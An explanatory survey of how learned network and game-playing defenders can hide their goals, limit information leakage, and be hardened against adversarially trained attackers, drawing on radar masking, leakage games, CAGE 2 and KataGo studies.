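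Suppose a shopper has 10 to spend on two goods. At prices of 1 and 2, the shopper buys 2 units of the first good and 4 of the second. At prices of 2 and 1, the shopper buys 4 units of the first and 2 of the second. Each purchase uses the whole budget. At the first prices, the second basket would have cost only 8, so the shopper evidently preferred the first basket. At the second prices, the first basket would have cost only 8, which implies the opposite preference. No goal for which more is always better can explain both purchases.

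Afriat's theorem turns this into a general test. If α_t is the list of prices in round t and β_t the response, a consistent goal exists exactly when the observer can find numbers u_t and positive numbers λ_t such that

$$u_s - u_t - \lambda_t\, \alpha_t^{\top}(\beta_s - \beta_t) \le 0 \quad \text{for all rounds } s \text{ and } t$$

Here u_t is the value of the response in round t, and λ_t is the value of a little more budget in that round. The observer can use any numbers that pass the test to construct a goal that fits the data. Many goals usually fit, so the observer gets a set of candidates.

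The radar's responses are the precision of its measurements in several modes. The target's manoeuvres act as prices, because they determine how much of a fixed limit each unit of precision uses up. The target can choose manoeuvres that make the responses as informative as possible.

### Masking the goal with small deviations

An observer can try to infer a radar's goal by testing candidate goals against the radar's responses. If the radar always responds optimally, its true goal usually passes this test by a wide margin. To mask the goal, the radar changes its responses just enough that the true goal passes only narrowly, which gives the observer less reason to single it out from the other candidates.

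In an example with two modes, the prices are 1 and 2 in one round and 2 and 1 in the next, the budget is 1, and the radar maximises the sum of the square roots of its two precisions. The two precisions therefore swap values between rounds. The test relies on each round's response exceeding the budget at the other round's prices, so the radar can weaken the evidence by choosing responses that exceed it by less.

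| Response | Precision in the cheaper and dearer mode | Cost of the other round's response | Loss in the true goal | Goal that it would fit exactly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 0.67 and 0.17 | 1.50 | None | Sum of the square roots |
| Partly masked | 0.50 and 0.25 | 1.25 | 1.4% | Product of the two precisions |
| Fully masked | 0.33 and 0.33 | 1.00 | 5.7% | The smaller of the two precisions |

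The cost in the third column exceeds the budget by 0.5, 0.25 and 0. With λ held constant, the margin shrinks in the same proportion. Halving the margin reduces the radar's performance by only 1.4%, while removing it reduces performance by four times as much. Near the best response, the performance loss grows with the square of the change, while the margin falls in direct proportion to the change, so the first part of the masking reduces performance very little.

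The 2021 study used 50 rounds and two modes. It looked for the smallest changes that left the true goal passing by no more than a chosen margin, for both a linear and a quadratic goal. For the same margin, the quadratic goal needed changes about a tenth as large as the linear goal did.

Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry (2022), in *How can a Radar Mask its Cognition?*, extended the method to four dimensions and minimised the performance lost. They chose the share η of the original margin to remove, from 0 for no masking to 1 for complete masking. (One paragraph of the paper describes η the other way round, but the main equation and figures use this meaning.) The loss rose with η, and they conclude that small losses are enough to confuse the observer considerably. Masking a quadratic goal again lost about a tenth as much performance as masking the other goal, this time a sum of square roots.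 But the two goals are in different units, so the factor of ten is a poor guide to how much performance another system would lose.

They also considered an observer with noisy measurements, who uses a statistical test to decide whether the radar has a consistent goal. The radar chooses responses that make this test wrongly reject the true goal more often, and a weight sets how much performance it will give up to do so. As the weight grows without limit, the radar stops adapting to the target and gives the same response in every round, so its responses reveal nothing about how it would adapt.

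Sometimes the observer already knows the goal and wants to find the radar's resource limits. Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry (2022), in *Inverse-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, mask those limits by letting the radar exceed them slightly. In their example, with 100 rounds and six dimensions, they removed between 5% and 95% of the margin, and the radar had to exceed its limits by more as the share removed grew. This doesn't work for a limit that the defender can't exceed, such as taking only one action per step.

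Even with a narrow margin, the radar's true goal still passes the test and stays on the observer's list, unless the radar removes the margin completely. The masking works against an observer who picks the goal that passes with the widest margin, but an observer who prepares for every goal on the list loses only time. The method also calculates all the responses together, after the radar has received every probe, whereas a network defender has to answer each of an intruder's actions before it sees the next one.

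### When the observer knows about the masking

All three radar studies assume that the observer takes the responses at face value, and leave observers who know about masking to future work. In the two-mode example, precisions of 0.50 and 0.25 could come from an honest radar that maximises their product or a partly masked one that maximises the sum of their square roots, and knowing that masking is possible isn't enough to determine which.

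If the observer also knows the method and the value of η, they can calculate the masked responses for each candidate goal and compare them with the record. Because the method has no random element, it protects against this observer only when different goals lead to the same masked responses. With complete masking in the example, any goal that has diminishing returns and treats the two modes alike would give 0.33 and 0.33 in both rounds, so the observer couldn't tell such goals apart. Complete masking also brings the full 5.7% loss for the radar. Partial masking reduces the loss, but an informed observer might be able to undo it.

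*Policy Gradient Methods for Information-Theoretic Opacity in Markov Decision Processes* (Shi and Udupa, 2025) presents a way to find a policy that keeps a secret from an observer who knows both the policy and how the environment behaves, but sees only part of what happens. The method measures secrecy by H(Z | Y), the uncertainty about the secret Z that remains after the observations Y, and maximises it while requiring a minimum level of performance. The paper proves that policies with a limited memory can keep a secret better than policies that respond only to the current state. For a network defender, Z could be the host with the most valuable data. The guarantee doesn't depend on hiding the method, so it is a better model than the radar studies for a defender whose files may leak.

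### Choosing the distribution that leaks least

An information leakage game treats the leak itself as the attacker's gain. Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2017), in *Information Leakage Games*, let the attacker and the defender each choose an action, which together determine how a secret affects what the attacker sees. Let π(x) be the probability that the secret is x before the attack, and C(x, y) the probability of observation y when the secret is x. One measure of the leak is the attacker's chance of guessing the secret in a single try:

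$$V(\pi, C) = \sum_y \max_x \pi(x)\, C(x,y)$$

Suppose an intruder has compromised two hosts, and each is equally likely to be the one that holds the valuable data. One policy restores the valuable host first, and another restores it second. An intruder who knows which policy the defender uses can identify the valuable host from the first restore, so V is 1 for both policies. If the defender secretly picks one of the two policies with equal probability each time, the first host restored is equally likely to be the valuable one or the other one, and V falls to 1/2, the same as for a blind guess.

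In an ordinary game, mixing two options that each cost the defender 1 would still cost 1. Here the mixture does better because the intruder no longer knows how to interpret the observation. An intruder who knew the draw could make the best guess for each policy, while one who doesn't has to use the same guess for both. Alvim and colleagues prove that the leak from a mixture is never larger than the average leak of its parts. (In the guard example of Xu and colleagues, the secret was the draw itself. Here the draw protects something else.)

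To find the best mixture, the defender minimises the leak under the most damaging attack:

$$\min_{\delta}\; \max_{a}\; V\Big(\pi, \sum_d \delta(d)\, C_{da}\Big)$$

where δ(d) is the probability of defence d, and C_da describes what the attacker sees when defence d meets attack a. The method starts with equal probabilities and finds the attack that currently learns most. It then shifts the probabilities slightly to reduce that leak, adjusts them so that they still add up to 1, and repeats with smaller and smaller shifts. Because mixing can't increase the leak, the search doesn't get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. It can become impractical when either side has a very large number of actions.

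Alvim and colleagues tried this on Crowds, a protocol that hides the sender of a message by passing it between users at random before delivering it. In their simulation, 30 phones form a local network. The attacker adds a spying device at one of nine sites, and the defender adds a helper at one of the same sites that immediately delivers every message it receives. The attacker identifies the correct sender between 5.46% and 9.50% of the time, depending on which sites the two sides choose. If the defender always puts the helper at the best single site, the attacker can succeed 9.32% of the time. The best random strategy puts the helper at one of two sites about 71% of the time and at one of the other seven the rest of the time, which limits the attacker to 8.76%.

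Most of that small gain arises because the attacker can't aim for an unprotected site, and hardly any because the observations are harder to interpret. Averaging the results for the single sites, weighted by the mixture's probabilities, also gives 8.76% against each of the attacker's two best sites. In the example with two hosts, the whole gain comes from making the observations harder to interpret, so a designer has to calculate which case applies.

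The game leaves out the losses that the defence itself causes, but Alvim and colleagues plan to add them. Suppose that the defender loses 10 more points by restoring the valuable host second than by restoring it first. Using each order half the time then loses an extra 5 points per incident on average. A designer might prefer to restore the valuable host first 60% of the time, which lowers the average extra loss to 4 points and gives the intruder a 60% chance of guessing correctly after one incident.

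The saving looks worse if the intruder can watch several incidents, a case that Alvim and colleagues also leave to future work. With the 60:40 mixture, each first restore gives the intruder about 0.08 nats of evidence, so after about 57 incidents the intruder can typically identify the valuable host at odds of 100 to 1. If the defender uses the even mixture and makes a fresh draw each time, the order of the restores never reveals which host is valuable.

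## Defending well even when the policy is known

A thief who copies a policy's files can read its probabilities, even if the policy randomises its behaviour. The Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs addressed this kind of loss in 1883, when he proposed that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. If the enemy captures a cipher machine, its users only have to choose a new key, which is easy because keys are short.

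The closest thing a learned defender has to a key is the random draw behind each action, which is new at every step. If the defender plays an optimal mixed strategy for a zero-sum game, the owner has to keep only the draws secret, as Kerckhoffs's principle requires. But training rarely produces such a policy, and the weights are harder to replace than a key. Retraining takes time, and the new policy may have the same weakness or perform worse, as some retrained versions of KEEP did.

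### The case for secrecy and the case against it

Secrecy helps because the most damaging attacks, such as Trident's, depend on rehearsal, and rehearsing on a live network risks discovery. Keeping the policy file private also takes much less work than removing every weakness from the policy.

A defender can't keep its policy fully secret, because it has to act where the intruder can see the results. If a vendor installs the same policy at many companies, a theft from one exposes them all, and copying the file may leave no sign of the theft. Secrecy also keeps outsiders from finding and reporting faults. Anyone can run the Go program KataGo, so after Wang and colleagues published their ring attack on it, online players were able to find further versions of the attack, and KataGo's developer added those positions to its training.

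An owner can keep the weights private and still judge the defender by how well it does against an attacker who has them.

### Planning for an attacker who sees everything

Game theorists model such an attacker with a one-sided partially observable game, in which one player sees the true state and the other has to infer it. *Compact Representation of Value Function in Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (2019) defines a version in which the informed player is uncertain only about the action the opponent is about to take. Zheng, Jung and Lin (2021), in *The Stackelberg Equilibrium for One-sided Zero-sum Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, also assume that the attacker knows the defender's strategy, and note that an attacker could learn it by observing the defender for a long time.

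For a single step, the least loss that the defender can guarantee is

$$v(b) = \min_{\eta} \sum_{s} b(s)\, \max_{a} \sum_{d} \eta(d)\, L_s(d,a)$$

where b(s) is the defender's estimate of the probability of state s, η(d) the probability of defence d, and L the loss when defence d meets attack a in state s. The maximum is inside the sum over states because the attacker knows the state and can choose a different attack in each. The minimum is outside because the defender has to use the same probabilities in all of them.

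Suppose the defender of the four-host network believes that an intruder is on host 2 with probability 0.6 and on host 3 with probability 0.4. It can restore one of the two. An intruder who stays on a host that the defender doesn't restore costs it 2 points. An intruder can also move to the other host, which uses up half the step, and then costs the defender 1 point if that host isn't the one restored. If the defender restores host 2 with probability x, its expected loss is

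$$0.6\max\{2(1-x),\,x\} + 0.4\max\{2x,\,1-x\}$$

The loss is lowest at x = 2/3, where it is about 0.93. The defender can guarantee this result even if the intruder knows x.

The guarantee makes the defender do worse against weaker attackers. Against a scripted intruder that never moves, restoring host 2 every time is best and loses 0.8, while the cautious defender still loses 0.93. But always restoring host 2 loses 1.4 against the informed intruder, who moves away from host 2 or stays on host 3. The cautious policy is better if more than about 22% of intruders are informed.

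Zheng and colleagues prove that linear programming can solve the single-step game. Over several steps, the attacker's actions reveal information to the defender. If intruders moved only when they were on host 2, a defender who noticed the move would know where they had come from. In this model, the attacker gives up some immediate gain to hide such information, so a defender that remembers what it has seen can limit even an attacker who knows its policy.

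One-sided games are easier to solve than games in which both sides have secrets. In a one-sided game, the attacker sees everything the defender sees and can calculate the defender's beliefs, so one set of beliefs is enough to plan for both. *Dynamic Programming for One-Sided Partially Observable Pursuit-Evasion Games* (2016) shows that strategies in a pursuit game can depend on only the pursuers' positions and their current beliefs about the evader, instead of the whole history. When both sides have secrets, exact methods quickly become impractical as the number of steps grows.

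A guarantee against a fully informed attacker also covers attackers who see less, since the informed attacker could always ignore the extra information. Khakpour and Parker (2022), in *Partially-Observable Security Games for Automating Attack-Defense Analysis*, use this fact to plan the defence of a real network. They map the ways an attacker could combine the network's known vulnerabilities and compute responses that meet a stated goal, such as keeping the probability of compromise below 10%. They knew of no practical tool for games with hidden information, so they convert the game into one where both sides see everything, and prove that the conversion is valid for some games and goals. The guarantee doesn't cover vulnerabilities that are missing from the map.

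### Training against successive attackers

Most networks are too large to solve this way, so designers try to approach the same result by training. One round of adversarial training has four steps:

1. Freeze the defender and train an attacker against it.
2. Add the attacker to a pool of past opponents.
3. Test the defender against everyone in the pool and decide how often to practise against each.
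4. Retrain the defender against that mixture, then start again.

The pool prevents the two sides from cycling through the same strategies. Suppose the first attacker targets host 2, and the defender learns to watch host 2 and neglect host 3. The next attacker targets host 3. A defender retrained only against the new attacker would neglect host 2 again, and the first attack would work as well as before. Training against both attackers pushes the defender towards a mixed strategy that covers both hosts.

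High scores against the pool show only that the defender has learned to beat those opponents. To test whether it is hard to exploit, researchers have to freeze the defender after training and train a new attacker against it. Of the three studies below, only the one on Go does this.

### A pool of scripted attackers

*PoolFlip* (Cadet, Boboila and colleagues, 2025) trains defenders for a simple game in which two players compete for control of one resource, such as a server. Neither player finds out automatically when the other has taken it. Each game lasts 100 steps. A player earns 1 point for each step it holds the resource, loses 1 point for checking who holds it, and loses 2 for taking it.

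The pool consists of five scripted attackers with different habits, such as striking at regular intervals or in bursts. After each round of training, the method tests the defender against all five and can adjust how often the defender meets each one. The most successful version counts a game as won if the defender holds the resource more than half the time.

| Defender | Average reward against the five attackers |
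|---|---|
| Five specialists, each trained against one attacker | 40.0 |
| One defender trained against the pool | 31.1 |
| One defender trained against the attackers in sequence | 23.2 |
| Best scripted defender | 13.8 |

The single defender earns 22% less than the specialists because it has to prepare for all five attackers at once. A company could avoid that loss only by recognising each attacker immediately and switching to the right specialist.

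The pool-trained defender averaged 32.3 against seven attackers it hadn't faced in training, and the defender trained in sequence averaged 14.2. The pool-trained defender scored slightly higher than it had in training, probably because of the choice of attackers. All seven are variants of the scripts in the pool, and six of them act less often than the originals, which makes them easier to resist. The seventh attacks in bursts of six moves instead of three, and against it the pool-trained defender earned only 4.2, compared with 27.1 against the original. No defender was trained specifically against the longer bursts, so it's unclear how much of that drop any defender could have avoided.

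Cadet and colleagues also added earlier versions of the trained program to the pool, which is possible because both sides of this game can use the same strategies. The defender then did worse against the scripted attackers because it learned mainly to beat its earlier versions. When an early version played a late one, the game became a stalemate, with both repeatedly checking the resource and taking it back. Cadet and colleagues expect this kind of training to be more useful in games with more possible actions.

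### Retraining a network defender

Potteiger and colleagues trained attackers against two defenders from the CAGE 2 competition: CardiffUni, which won it, and KEEP. Network attacks are hard to learn because the reward comes only after many correct steps, so the researchers used a behaviour tree, a diagram that divides a task into stages, to reward the attacker for completing each stage. In some tests, the attacker could also flood hosts with traffic and use exploits that are harder to detect.

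The table gives the share of steps in which the attacker disrupted the critical server. For the staged reward, it shows the better of two versions of the method.

| Defender | Attacker's actions | Scripted attackers | Trained with the standard reward | Trained with the staged reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CardiffUni | Original | 0 | 0.03 | 0.66 |
| CardiffUni | Original and new | 0 | 0.24 | 0.73 |
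| KEEP | Original | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| KEEP | Original and new | 0 | 0.15 | 0.63 |

CardiffUni failed even when the attacker had no new actions. It would have looked secure if tested only with the standard reward, much as HMARL4 looked secure against the plain reinforcement learning attacker.

Potteiger and colleagues then retrained KEEP against a mixture of the new attacker and the two scripted ones. With both new actions available, its average score against the trained attacker rose from −894.1 to −39.7, and the attacker no longer disrupted the server. When the only new action was the stealthier exploit, the attacker still succeeded 8% of the time. Retraining slightly weakened KEEP against the scripted attackers. With both new actions available, its score against BLine, which knows the network, fell from −14.9 to −21.2. On these figures, retraining raises KEEP's average score if more than about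 0.7% of intruders resemble the trained attacker and the rest resemble BLine.

These results show that retraining can repair a known weakness. After retraining KEEP against an attacker, Potteiger and colleagues tested it against that same attacker and did not train a new one against it.

### Fresh attackers against defended Go programs

In the most thorough test, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024, *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*) examined three defenses for a Go program and trained new attackers against each. These attackers had the same access to the target's neural network as in the original ring attack.

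KataGo's developer had already tried the first defence. From December 2022, a small share of KataGo's practice games, at first 0.08%, started from hand-made positions based on the ring attack. The original attacker stopped winning, but after Wang and colleagues trained it further, it won 47% of games against a version from May 2023. Tseng and colleagues found a different weakness in the December 2023 version. Their attacker got KataGo to give away two stones in a position where the rule against repeating earlier positions stopped it from recapturing. Training this attacker took 6% of the computing power used to train its target.

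For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds of adversarial training. In each round, the defender played 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, while still learning from games played in earlier rounds. When it searched 256 positions per move, the defender soon won more than 95% of its games against each attacker it trained against, but new attackers still found ways to beat it.

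The third defence replaced KataGo's neural network, which processes the board in small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. KataGo's developer had suggested that this local processing might explain why KataGo overlooked large rings.

| Defence | Positions searched per move | Games won by a new attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
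| Hand-made positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The rows for nine rounds describe two different attackers. The one that won 81% of games used less than 5% of the defender's training compute, but it won only 4% when the defender searched 4,096 positions per move. The other used 26% of the defender's training compute and remained dangerous at much higher levels of search. The defence therefore made attacks require more compute but did not make them impossible.

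All the attackers from the nine rounds used some form of the ring attack. They varied the size and position of the ring and the stones inside it, but human players find these versions about equally easy to defend against. The program had apparently learned to recognise particular rings and not the general danger, so each variation was a new problem for it.

Finding new weaknesses took much more computing power than repairing known ones: over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much as training the defenders. A defender that could detect a new attack and retrain quickly would therefore have an advantage. But it has to detect the attack first, and on a real network the first successful attack may already be a serious breach. Tseng and colleagues suggest testing defences that update while the attacker is still learning, so that the attacker no longer trains against a fixed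 policy.

They consider Go an easy case for a defender, because the rules allow few moves and the programs are far stronger than people. If they are right, a network defender will be at least as hard to make robust. But their attackers had unlimited access to the target, so the results are most relevant when a runnable copy of a network defender has leaked.

### Rotating between policies

An owner who can't make one policy robust can switch between several. This works if the owner replaces each policy before an intruder can identify it and use the right counter-policy.

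Suppose a defender loses 1 point per response against an unprepared intruder and 3 against a prepared one, and the intruder needs 20 responses to identify the policy in use. If the defender switches policies after every 200 responses, the intruder is prepared for 180 of them, and the average loss is 2.8 points per response. If the defender switches after every 25, the intruder is prepared for only 5, and the average loss falls to 1.4. The defender's owner should choose the next policy at random, since an intruder who knows the order has to identify only the first.

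An intruder with copies of all the policies may not need to identify the one in use, because they can train an attack against the whole rotation. Rotation then helps more if the policies have different weaknesses. The table gives the loss per response for two policies that the defender uses equally often.

| Attack | Loss with policy 1 | Loss with policy 2 | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aimed at policy 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
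| Aimed at policy 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Aimed at a shared weakness | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 |

Rotation cuts the loss from 3 to 2 if the policies have no weakness in common. If they share one, the intruder uses the third attack, and rotation barely reduces the loss, however often the defender switches.

In Go, the alternatives shared a weakness. The last attacker from the nine rounds could beat every earlier version of the defender, even when those versions searched many positions, so rotating among them would have given little protection. A new network design didn't remove the weakness either. Without any training against the vision transformer, the original ring attacker won 2.5% of its games against it when it searched 512 positions per move. Tseng and colleagues suspect the cause is self-play, the training method the programs share, in which a program practises only against an opponent with the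 same blind spots.

CardiffUni already chooses between two policies, one trained against each of the scripted CAGE 2 attackers. It picks one by a fixed rule, based on which attacker it seems to be facing, so it isn't a test of random rotation. But it shows that two policies built for known attackers can both fail against a third.

Before relying on rotation, an owner can check whether the policies share weaknesses by training an attacker against each one and running it against the others. If the attacks transfer, the owner needs policies that differ more, perhaps because they use different sensors or were trained against different opponents. Retraining the same design from a new random starting point may not be enough. Each additional policy also needs its own testing and is another file that could be stolen.

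### Limiting what an attacker can rehearse against

The weights need the strictest control, but keeping them secret isn't enough. The Go attackers never read their targets' weights and only needed to run the networks on positions they chose. A service that lets outsiders submit any alert pattern and see the defender's response would give an attacker nearly the same opportunity. The owner can restrict who may run the defender, limit how many queries each user may make, and investigate unusual use.

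Old versions need the same protection as the current one, but withholding them doesn't prevent an attack. The attacker that won 81% of games against the Go program after the program's nine rounds of training never practised against the versions from the first eight. It started from an attacker that had learned to beat the public, undefended KataGo.

Simulators such as CybORG and PoolFlip are public, and restricting them now would achieve little. The sensitive part is the configuration that makes a simulator resemble a particular company's network, including the hosts, connections, false alarm rate and training rewards. An attacker who had this configuration could train a similar defender and look for weaknesses that the real one is likely to share.

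An attacker who obtains logs of alerts and the defender's responses can use them to train a copy of the defender's policy. A company needs these logs to investigate incidents, but it can store alerts and responses separately, limit who can combine them, and delete them when they are no longer needed. The same limits should apply to logs shared with outside contractors.

Attackers can also practice against published code. CardiffUni's code is on GitHub, and Potteiger and colleagues could run 12,500 simulated episodes each time they trained an attacker. Researchers have good reasons to publish, since it lets others check their results and find faults. A company can still use a published method if it trains its own weights on its own network and keeps them private. An attacker then can't practice against the exact policy, but any weakness in the method will remain.

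The owner can use the same material to train new attackers against each new defender before releasing it. The owner should use several training methods, because training with the standard reward alone would have missed most of CardiffUni's weakness.
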